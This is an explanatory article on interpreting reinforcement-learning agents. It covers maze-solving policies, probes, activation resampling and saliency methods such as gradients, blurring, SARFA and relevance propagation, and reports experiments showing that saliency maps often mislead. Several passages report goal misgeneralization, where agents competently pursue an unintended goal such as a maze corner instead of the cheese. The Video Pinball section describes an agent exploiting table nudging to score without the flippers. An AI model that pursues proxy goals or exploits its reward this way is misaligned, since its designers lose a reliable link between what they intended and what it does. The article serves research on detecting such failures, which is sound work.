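# Mechanistic interpretability of reinforcement-learning agents: feature maps, saliency maps and maze experiments

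## What a trained agent contains and how it can be examined

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a reward, which is a number that records how well things went. Over many attempts, the training procedure makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The program is usually a neural network, so training produces a few million numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what those numbers compute. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that such work must examine a network's internals as well as its inputs and outputs, and must test claims about causes by intervening.

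Game-playing agents are a minor branch of interpretability research. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues remarked in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) that far less interpretability work existed on them than on other networks. But the question of what goal, if any, a trained network pursues is unusually clear-cut for agents.

### A mouse, a maze and a reward

Suppose a mouse is in a maze that holds one piece of cheese. The mouse is the *agent*. At each step it receives an *observation*, a 64×64-pixel colour picture of the maze, and responds with an *action*: up, down, left, right or stay put. Reaching the cheese brings a *reward* of 10 and ends the episode. Researchers distinguish the observation from the *state*, the agent's full situation, because in many tasks the agent receives only part of it. In this maze the picture shows everything, so the two hardly differ.

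The *policy* is the function that turns an observation into a probability for each action, say 0.7 for up and 0.2 for right. The *value function*, as standardly defined, estimates the total reward to expect from a state if the agent keeps following its policy (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Later rewards usually count for slightly less. With a typical discount of 0.999 per step, a 10-point piece of cheese a hundred steps away is worth about 9 points. In the maze agents from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022), the policy and the value function are two small output networks on top of one large shared network, so most of the computation is used for both.

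Policy-gradient training lets the current network play for a while and keeps a record of observations, actions and rewards. For each action it then estimates an *advantage*, which is roughly how much more reward followed than the value function had predicted. It nudges every weight in the network in the direction given by the average of

∇ log π(action | observation) × advantage,

where π is the policy and ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. Actions that turned out better than expected become more probable, and disappointing ones less so. A second term pulls the value function towards the rewards that actually arrived.

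Large updates can ruin a policy, so proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method used in most of the cases here, limits the incentive for them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares the new probability of each action with the old one and stops crediting improvement once their ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy gave a good move a probability of 0.5, raising it past 0.6 brings no further credit.

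The reward affects training only through the advantage, as a multiplier. The network never receives the reward as an input, and no part of training writes a description of cheese into the weights.

### How the network processes the picture

A convolutional network turns the picture into further grids of numbers. It slides a small grid of weights, a *filter*, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. Suppose floor pixels have the value 1 and wall pixels 0, and take a corridor two pixels wide with wall on either side. (This is close to life size: in the largest mazes one square covers about two and a half pixels.)

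```
patch of maze         filter

0  0  1  1  0  0      -1  0  1
0  0  1  1  0  0      -1  0  1
0  0  1  1  0  0      -1  0  1
```

Each row of the first three columns gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows together give 3. One pixel further right, the filter covers 0, 1, 1 in each row, and the sum is again 3. The next two positions cover 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, and each gives −3. The sum would be 0 over solid wall or open floor. Networks commonly replace negative numbers with zero at some later point, which here leaves 3, 3, 0, 0, so that only the left-hand edge of the corridor is marked.

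The resulting grid is a *channel*, each number in it is an *activation*, and a picture of the grid is a *feature map*. A real first-layer filter has 27 weights, nine each for red, green and blue. A layer contains many filters, each with its own output channel. The filters in the next layer cover all of those channels at once, so they can combine edges into corners and corners into larger shapes. Training sets the weights, and it tends to produce edge detectors even though no one specifies them. Barez and colleagues trace this observation to 2014 work on image classifiers, which found edges in early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found much the same in a maze agent, whose first-layer channels respond to walls, paths and corners.

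That agent has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. Its grids of activations shrink along the way, and by the middle of the network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers in all. Each position in a channel corresponds to a 4 × 4 block of pixels. Because the channels preserve the maze's spatial layout, a researcher can lay one over the maze and see where it is active.

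### One reward, several goals

Suppose the cheese is always in the top-right corner during training. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the top-right corner" then earn 10 points in the same mazes at the same moments. Every advantage and every change to the weights is the same for both goals, so nothing in the training record could favour one over the other.

Langosco and colleagues, who trained mice this way, call such a reward underspecified. The solution the agent learns then depends on the *inductive bias* of the network and the training algorithm, which is their built-in tendency to find some solutions before others. The researchers expect the agent to learn whichever solution is easier to learn or gives more frequent feedback.

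The same ambiguity can arise between an object's colour and its shape. The same researchers trained another mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random spots, then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The line had always been yellow in training, so no one could have predicted this choice from the reward alone.

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent, outside its training conditions, competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. A mouse that gets stuck in a dead end has instead lost its skill, which is a less worrying failure. In this literature, a "goal" is a target that predicts where the agent goes across many situations, and the word does not imply that the agent has desires.

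### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest way to tell which of two goals an agent is pursuing is to watch it where the goals call for different moves. The first few moves are informative if the cheese is at the bottom left and the corner is at the top right, but not if both lie down the same corridor. The policy's probabilities also show how strongly the agent favors a move, which is not visible on screen, where a turn taken with probability 0.51 looks the same as one taken with probability 0.99.

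Well-chosen levels can distinguish between similar hypotheses about what an agent has learned. In CoinRun, a platform game, the player runs right towards a coin beside an end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested whether a CoinRun agent had learned to go to the wall or simply to go right by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two outputs of the same network therefore indicated different targets, and a researcher who had looked only at the value function would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

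However, behaviour is weak evidence about mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give identical outputs on every test but compute them in radically different ways, one of which breaks when conditions change. Tests can show that an agent has a capability, but not that it lacks one. For any finite set of mazes, there are also two different goals that would produce the same behaviour in every maze.

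Saliency maps score each region of the input picture by how strongly it affects a chosen output, such as the probability of "up". The scores are computed either from gradients or by altering the region and running the network again. A high score for a corner shows that the output is sensitive to that corner in this picture, but not why. The corner might be a destination, or it might contain a wall that blocks the way. In CoinRun, even the signs of the scores made little sense. Deadly buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value estimate, so Langosco and colleagues used only the magnitudes.

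*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show that part of the trouble is using a single score at all. The network in the example adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by first computing 3 + 4 and 5 + 2. Integrated gradients, a standard scoring method, assigns 7 to each of these intermediate sums. The scores are correct, but they don't show which inputs went into which sum.

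Researchers can also examine the activations directly, by looking at feature maps or by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict some fact from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it, and most overclaiming in this field comes from assuming that it does.

Geiger and colleagues built a second network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. The first of its three internal units holds i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the other two. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error, but setting that unit to 100 would leave the output at 6.

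The risk is greater for the mouse than this toy example suggests. The cheese is visible in the picture, so a sufficiently good probe could locate it from the raw pixels alone. Finding the cheese's position in a later layer therefore shows only that the layers in between preserved this information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work largely assumed that models use what probes find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats probes only as a way to suggest hypotheses.

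Recent experiments support the caution. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features a probe relies on with those that influence the model's own output. Switching off features common to both flipped the output far more often than switching off the same number of features that only the probe relied on. The probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target, but the directions they found failed when tested by intervention, even on a toy transformer with exhaustive data. Penalising large weights, with the penalty tuned by intervention, mostly fixed this. So when a probe's direction fails such a test, the network may still use the same information along a direction the probe missed.

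One way to test a claim about what a network computes is to change its activations and see how the output changes. The cleanest version is *resampling*, which replaces some activations with those the network computes on another input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone claims that one unit holds x + y, to which the network then adds z. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the output is 6. If the claim is right, replacing the unit's value with the one it takes on 4, 5 and 6 should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs, the unit carries the sum and the output depends on it.

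In the mouse version, researchers take a channel that seems to mark the cheese and replace its activations with those from a maze where the cheese is elsewhere. If the network uses the channel for the cheese's location, the mouse should move as though the cheese were in the new place. Mini and colleagues add a necessary control, using activations from a different maze with the cheese in the same place, which should leave the moves unchanged. If the moves change, the channel may be carrying something else, such as the layout of the walls. Researchers can also overwrite an activation by hand or add a *steering vector*, which is the difference between two sets of activations.

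Only this last kind of evidence bears directly on whether the policy uses the information, but it has weaknesses. A null result is ambiguous because other channels may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. A large edit can produce activations that no real maze would, and the policy's response to them may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Barez and colleagues also warn that changing a behaviour with an edit is a much weaker achievement than identifying its mechanism, and that an edit that works in one setting may fail in another. Even if a policy depends on the cheese's position, the cheese may not be its goal, since the position might serve merely as a landmark. To call the cheese a goal, one would want the edits to redirect the mouse towards the new location in many mazes.

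### Why mazes suit this work

Most of the maze studies use Procgen, a collection of 16 simple video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built it to test whether agents learn general skills, and described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. All 16 games share the same 15 action outputs, which in the maze game have only five distinct effects, moving in one of four directions or doing nothing.

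Kruskal's algorithm generates the maze by removing walls only between areas that are not yet connected, so the finished maze has no loops and exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. A researcher can compute this path and know, at each junction, which move leads to the cheese and which to the corner. Few other tasks make it so clear what an agent with a given goal would do next.

By default, the games also require little or no memory, and Cobbe and colleagues found that networks without memory did about as well as networks with it. In a network without memory, the next move's probabilities depend only on a single picture and the activations computed from it.

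The unlimited levels also reduce the chance that an agent succeeds by memorisation. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on small sets of levels overfit badly, and that they could need as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000. When one of their mice finds its way through a new maze, memorised moves are an unlikely explanation, and it makes sense to ask where it is going. High scores are harder to interpret in the Atari games that had long been the standard test. Agents in those games keep meeting nearly the same situations, so a high score may reflect a general skill or a memorised sequence of moves.

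## Atari players: how a saliency map is made and what it seemed to show

Researchers usually drew saliency maps to investigate how Atari agents achieved their scores. The agents play games from the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, and those in this section learn from little more than the pixels on the screen.

### Saliency from gradients

The simplest kind of map comes from work on image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a model whose score is just a weighted sum of the pixels. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but for images very close to a given one it behaves approximately like one. The weights of this approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, so the map is

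M(i, j) = max over colours c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|,

where I is the image and S is the chosen output, such as an agent's score for "fire". A single backward pass through the network gives every derivative at once, which makes the method very cheap. The table of derivatives is called the Jacobian, and papers on agents often speak of Jacobian saliency.

A derivative measures how the agent's output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. If brightening a black pixel in an empty part of the screen would raise the score for "fire", that pixel is marked as important, even if nothing ever appears there in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found that Jacobian maps of Atari agents were generally poor, and attributed this to such physically meaningless changes.

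### Saliency from blurring

Their alternative was to damage a small part of the picture in a way that makes visual sense, and to measure how much the network's output moves. They start with the current frame I, in greyscale and 80 pixels square, and make a blurred copy A of it. They then mix the two using a mask M, a bell-shaped bump centred on the point (i, j) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels:

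I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M.

M is close to 0 far from the point, so the frame is unchanged there, while the blurred copy replaces it near the point. A ball in the blurred area becomes a smudge, which makes its position less certain. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring over the more obvious method of covering the spot with a grey square, because a square adds edges and a colour that the network may react to.

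They run the network on the altered frame and compare its *logits* with the original ones. Logits are the raw scores, one per action, that the softmax function turns into probabilities: the probability of an action is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions. The saliency of the point for the policy is half the summed squared change in the logits, and a separate score does the same for the value estimate V:

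S_policy(i, j) = ½ Σₐ [logitₐ(I) − logitₐ(I′)]²

S_value(i, j) = ½ [V(I) − V(I′)]².

Doing this at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 altered versions of each frame. The researchers enlarge the resulting grid of scores to the size of the screen and lay it over the game, usually with the policy's scores in blue and the value function's in red.

Suppose an agent has two actions, with logits 2.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2 and 0.9. The score is half the sum of the squared changes, (0.8² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.40. The probability of the first action falls from 0.82 to 0.57, so the ball clearly matters to the choice. Now suppose blurring another region raises both logits by 1, to 3.0 and 1.5. The score is 1.0, two and a half times as high. But softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is still 1.5, so the first action keeps its probability of 0.82.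 This region looks brighter than the ball on the saliency map, even though blurring it has no effect on what the agent does.

### Scoring only the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, objected to scores of this kind because they add up changes over all actions. Their main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but the older scores mark it as important because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays.

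Their replacement, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), combines two quantities. It uses the Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the reward to expect after each action, and passes them through softmax. The first quantity is the fall in the chosen action's share when a feature is removed or blurred:

Δp = P(chosen action | original) − P(chosen action | altered).

The second measures whether the change also reshuffled the other actions. Leave out the chosen action, apply softmax to the rest before and after the change, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they separate. Then

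K = 1 / (1 + D) and S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. The example above has only one other action, so D = 0 and K = 1. Using the logits as Q-values, the ball has Δp = 0.24 and scores 0.39. The region that raised both logits equally has Δp = 0 and scores 0.

The second quantity can have little influence on S. Suppose three actions have values 2, 0 and 0. If a change raises both of the lower values to 1, the chosen action's probability drops from 0.79 to 0.58 and S is 0.35. If the change raises only one of them, to 1.49, the chosen action's probability drops by the same amount, but the other two actions are no longer equal and S is only slightly lower, at 0.34. In small action sets like those of many Atari games, Δp mostly determines S.

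On Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, Puri and colleagues show maps with tighter highlights than the blurring score gives. Their numerical evidence comes from chess, where forty club-level players solved 72 per cent of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57 per cent with no map, and 41 per cent with maps made using the score of Greydanus and colleagues. Irrelevant highlights apparently made players do worse. But a map can help a person find a good move without accurately showing how the program found it. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested accuracy on Atari agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They found that the blurring score depended little on the weights of the network's output layer until they restricted the score to the chosen action. SARFA captured action choices best, though no method was best everywhere.

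SARFA also shares some limits with the method it replaced. Removing a piece cannot show how important an empty square is, and testing features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination.

### Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues trained their agents for 40 million frames with an actor-critic method, a form of policy-gradient training. The networks had a memory that carried information from one frame to the next. The agents played well above human level in three games, and the researchers watched saliency videos of them to look for their strategies.

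The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From ordinary video, Greydanus and colleagues had thought that the agent first lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top, but the saliency maps suggested otherwise to them. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle. Once the shot was on its way, the highlight moved to the ball. They concluded that the agent exploited the game's determinism by making a precise series of moves that reliably won the point against this opponent, so it hardly needed to follow the ball.

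This account is plausible, but the map is weak evidence for it. A low score on the ball means that blurring it in one frame barely changed the logits. The method leaves earlier frames untouched, so the agent's memory may still hold the ball's course. An agent that depended heavily on the ball could therefore produce the same map. Testing the agent against a different opponent, or with a ball that changed course in mid-flight, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

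Greydanus and colleagues asked whether the Space Invaders agent targeted individual aliens or sprayed shots at dense groups. The policy's saliency would settle on one alien, the agent would fire at it, and the value function's saliency would then highlight the same alien shortly before the hit. The researchers took this as aiming. The maps of half-trained agents lacked this pattern and highlighted the shields in front of the ship. The researchers described these agents as firing upward without aim.

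In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces above the bricks, scoring repeatedly. The researchers expected promising tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the far left of the wall became salient within a single frame and, in their example, stayed salient for about 70 frames. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

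That highlight appeared in the value function's map, while the policy's map mainly marked the ball and the paddle. As the CoinRun agent's permeable wall showed, a network's policy and value function can indicate different targets. The Breakout value map shows that the bricks on the left affected how much reward the network predicted, but not that the agent was aiming at them. Later experiments on Breakout and another game, Amidar, tested such interpretations directly.

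The maps were perhaps more useful for agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps for several partly trained agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards. They found that an agent caught by a ghost received a reward of zero rather than a penalty. The researchers needed the maps only as a hint about where to look, and they could check the explanation in the game's rules.

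### The hint pixels

For most Atari agents, nobody knows in advance what the network depends on, so a saliency map can't be checked against a known answer. Greydanus and colleagues therefore built agents for which they knew the answer. They added a row of hint pixels to the top of each frame, one per action, and lit the pixel for the action a strong "expert" agent was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames, which the agents could do just by using the hint pixels. Control agents were trained the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself.

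The researchers stopped training after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. They could not distinguish the two groups by behaviour alone, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. Bright spots appeared on the hint pixels only for the agents that had learned to rely on those pixels.

This is good evidence that the method can detect a strong dependence on a small, isolated cue, but it is a much easier test than the kill shot. The cue was in a fixed place, away from everything else on the screen, and gave away the answer in every frame. The agents had also learned by imitation rather than from reward.

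The researchers then showed two Breakout agents, one of each kind, to 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched ordinary videos first and then the same videos with saliency maps, and each time said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
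| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Of the 31 people, 11 answered correctly after the plain videos and 18 after seeing the maps. With the maps, 67.7 per cent also identified the hint pixels as the main thing the first agent used. The improvement is modest, since 13 people still chose the wrong agent or could not decide. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement.

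### Passing relevance backwards

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the output among the pixels of the picture, so that their shares add up to the output. A gradient instead describes how the output would change if the picture did. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to Atari agents in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

The division proceeds one layer at a time, from the output back to the picture. Each unit hands its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

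Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, typically its activation times the connecting weight, and k runs over all the units that feed j. Suppose an output of 10 receives 8 from unit A and 2 from unit B. A then has a relevance of 8 and B of 2. If a ball pixel supplied three quarters of A's input, and a paddle pixel supplied the remaining quarter along with all of B's, the ball receives 6 and the paddle 2 + 2 = 4. The total is still 10.

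Some choices in this procedure are conventions. For the Atari networks, Lapuschkin and colleagues counted only positive contributions, except in the first layer. There they distributed relevance in proportion to the squared weights, because black pixels have the value 0 and would otherwise receive no relevance. The procedure can stop at a hidden layer to score internal features, an approach that later work on CoinRun develops.

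Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six deep Q-networks (DQN) on Breakout. A DQN agent estimates a Q-value for every action and usually takes the action with the highest value. They saved each network 200 times during training and computed maps for the same recorded frames at every stage, so any change in the maps had to come from the network. They measured the relevance per pixel on each object, relative to the average over the screen. The ball gained relevance first, and the paddle a few stages later. From about the fortieth stage, relevance also rose on the cleared bricks at the sides of the wall, levelling off around the eightieth. They link this rise to the discovery of tunneling.

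Gradient maps of the same networks were strongest around the ball rather than on it, apparently marking where a ball would change the prediction most. They assigned no importance to the tunnel at any stage. Both methods were applied correctly, but only the LRP maps showed any sign of the change in strategy, and a researcher who used them alone would have had no reason to doubt it.

In Video Pinball, the LRP maps never highlighted the flippers. The agent had learned to steer the ball by nudging the table gently enough to avoid the game's tilt penalty. It passed the ball through one switch four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it across the table to another switch that it could trigger indefinitely. This interpretation is easier to trust than the one about tunnels, because anyone watching the agent play can see that it scores without the flippers.

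### Attention over the course of training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of measurement into a general procedure. They label the objects in 50 fixed game images and use LRP to find the units in the last hidden layer that together carry 90 per cent of the output's relevance. They trace each of those units back to the pixels, weight the resulting maps by the units' relevance, and add up the relevance that falls on each object. The agent's "attention" to an object is their name for that object's share of the relevance. Repeating the measurement during training gives an attention trajectory.

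The study compared four training algorithms on four Atari games, with ten agents for each combination. In Breakout, attention moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. Attention to the bricks then climbed back to about 60 per cent in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but stayed near 20 per cent in those trained with PPO and A2C, which are both policy-gradient methods.

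Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the colour of the wall, where all the agents had low attention, had no measurable effect on any of them. This is much stronger evidence than a map alone, because the maps predicted which agents would fail and the test could have contradicted that prediction. It shows that the DQN and QR-DQN agents depended on how the bricks looked, but not what their networks used the bricks for.

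Part of the difference seems to come from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. Larger buffers raised attention to the bricks from about 25 to about 60 per cent. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, so the buffer cannot fully explain the difference.

The measure has its own biases. In a custom version of Pong, doubling the size of the ball increased attention to it even in untrained networks. When the researchers repeated their main Atari comparisons with gradients, with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, and with blurring, the broad patterns held but the percentages changed. In a separate task, where a simulated arm had to press coloured buttons, agents trained with moving buttons had more attention on them than agents trained with fixed buttons. This difference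 was statistically significant with LRP, while gradients showed a difference in the same direction but the test was inconclusive.

Beylier and colleagues also used the custom Pong game for a test closer to the question of goals. They trained some A2C agents with a second ball that brought no reward. Others earned a point for each return of the second ball and lost one for each miss, on top of the normal rewards for the first. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball attended mostly to the first, while the others attended mostly to the second. The researchers then gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that got more of their attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. Agents that had never earned anything from the second ball still went for it in some trials, and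 their maps had shown some attention to it throughout.

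## Breakout and Amidar: testing whether saliency maps explain behaviour

Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, a test that could have shown that their maps were misleading. Such tests were rare when Atrey, Clary and Jensen's *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed the use of saliency maps on game-playing agents. Of the 90 papers it considered, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and those 11 made 46 claims.

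In all 46 claims, a bright region was taken to be what the agent was focusing on. Forty also included an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, including those about the Pong kill shot and Breakout's "tunneling mode", all without such evidence.

One team that tested its claims suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside it. The agent walked past the pellet. When the same team turned a formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, the agent kept shooting from the far left and failed to clear them. Another team suspected that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had not learned to surface for air. They let it play several more games, in which it mostly died of suffocation. The results supported all three claims, although researchers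 may be less inclined to publish a check that contradicts their claims.

It is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove some of the other claims, such as one paper's statement that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

A game stores the position of every object and draws each frame from that data. Saliency methods usually alter the frame after the game has drawn it, a change that Atrey and colleagues call a *distortion*. Adding a grey patch or blurring the ball may produce an image that the game could never draw, and training does not prepare the network to respond sensibly to such images.

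Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's internal record and let the game draw the new frame. Such a change can test a claim only if it leaves the relevant concept intact, which they call *semantics-preserving*. For example, sliding Breakout's whole wall of bricks sideways moves a tunnel but keeps it a tunnel. Moving the player is riskier because it also alters the distance to every enemy, and a researcher may not know which difference mattered. This is a *fat-hand* intervention, a term from causal modelling for a change that disturbs more than the experimenter intended.

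They also proposed a template for stating claims so that an experiment could contradict them:

{X} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {R}, resulting in {B}.

X is something on the screen, R is what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and B is a pattern of behaviour over many frames. In the tunnel story, the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The saliency map is direct evidence only for the first part, that the bricks are salient.

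Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game's internal state as they like. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with the policy-gradient method A2C, then drew gradient maps, blurring maps and object maps. An object map is made by painting out a whole object and measuring the change in the network's output.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

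The first experiment started from a frame where the saliency map was bright around a tunnel. If this meant that the agent recognised tunnels, the brightness should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved. Instead, the brightness faded when Atrey and colleagues slid the bricks left and grew when they slid them right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks. They then mirrored the brick pattern, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. None of these changes preserved the original brightness pattern.

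So the brightness depended on where the tunnel was, and a bright tunnel in one place is poor evidence that the agent has a general concept of tunnels. But the experiment measured only the maps, not whether the agent sent the ball towards the relocated tunnel. An agent that had always dug on one side during training might aim well there and have learned nothing about the other side. Atrey and colleagues rightly conclude only that the tunnel hypothesis does not hold for all possible tunnels.

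### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright as the player on the saliency maps, which is odd because the score isn't needed to choose a direction. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might be using the score to track its position. The game is deterministic, so an agent that always takes the same route will always have the same score at the same junction, and could learn which way to turn at each score.

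They altered the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 games of each, looking at the first 1,000 time steps. In one version the score reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, and in another it changed to a random number at the same intervals. In the third it stayed fixed, and in the fourth it started at 3,000 and counted down.

The agent's reward changed in all four versions, usually because it died early, and disordered scores in particular made it play worse. The score's brightness on the maps hardly changed. For each version, Atrey and colleagues correlated the change in reward with the change in brightness, both measured against the normal game:

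| Change to the score | Object maps | Blurring maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 at intervals | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random at intervals | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

In the main results, which use object maps, the correlations range from 0.041 to 0.274, so the change in brightness accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in the change in reward. According to the main text, only one of these correlations is statistically significant, but the p-values in the appendix make three of the four significant. This discrepancy matters little for the argument, which rests on how weak the correlations are. The p-values are also probably too small, since consecutive moments of a game are not independent observations.

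The agent played worse when the score was scrambled, so the maps had highlighted something that affected its play. They could not show how the agent used the score, or which changes to the score would do harm. Atrey and colleagues say that saliency underdetermines behaviour, meaning that much the same map is compatible with quite different play. The experiment also does not establish the place-marker explanation, because a score of 3,000 at the start of a game is unfamiliar to the network and might upset its play for some other reason.

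### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies seemed to become brighter on the maps as they approached the player. This would suggest that the agent had learned to detect nearby enemies so that it could avoid them. To check, they first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared the brightness of each of the five enemies with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured the brightness again.

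They report no correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the saliency maps, even in ordinary play, but the results in their appendix are less clear-cut. On the blurring maps, all five enemies were brighter when they were near, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. On the object maps, one enemy was brighter when near (−0.275) and another when far away (0.119). The appendix lists a correlation of −0.298 for a third, but this is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the listed p-value of 0.35.

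The association largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. The correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04 on the object maps, and the gradient maps did not change. On the blurring maps, only one enemy still showed a significant effect in the expected direction (−0.126). The researchers had moved that enemy most often because it was salient most often, and the samples for the other four may have been too small to detect a similar effect.

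This is a stronger argument against relying on maps than finding no correlation would have been, because an observer of the blurring maps would have seen a real pattern and still been largely wrong about its cause. The brightness may have depended on something that tends to accompany closeness in ordinary play, such as the part of the board where the player and the enemies meet. As in Breakout, the experiment tested the maps and not the agent's skill. The agent may avoid nearby enemies well without this showing up as brightness.

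Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". They tested two games and one kind of agent, which lacked the memory that Greydanus and colleagues' agents had. Their results show that plausible interpretations of a saliency map can be wrong, but not how often they are.

### Scrambling the network

When a hypothesis drawn from a saliency map fails, the map may have misrepresented the network, or a person may have misread an accurate map. Huber and colleagues point out that Atrey's experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Their own benchmark, which does not rely on human interpretation, compares five saliency methods that work by altering the input image. It uses DQN agents trained on Breakout, Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite.

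The first part of the benchmark uses a check that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and drew a new map after each step. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change as random weights replace the trained ones.

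Plain gradient maps changed when the network's layers were scrambled, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even with every layer scrambled. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With some other methods, the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map after several stages of scrambling, but a bird in the picture was still recognisable, so someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map for an explanation.

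A second check used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. A large network can memorise these labels, but it cannot learn from them which features make a digit a 0. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

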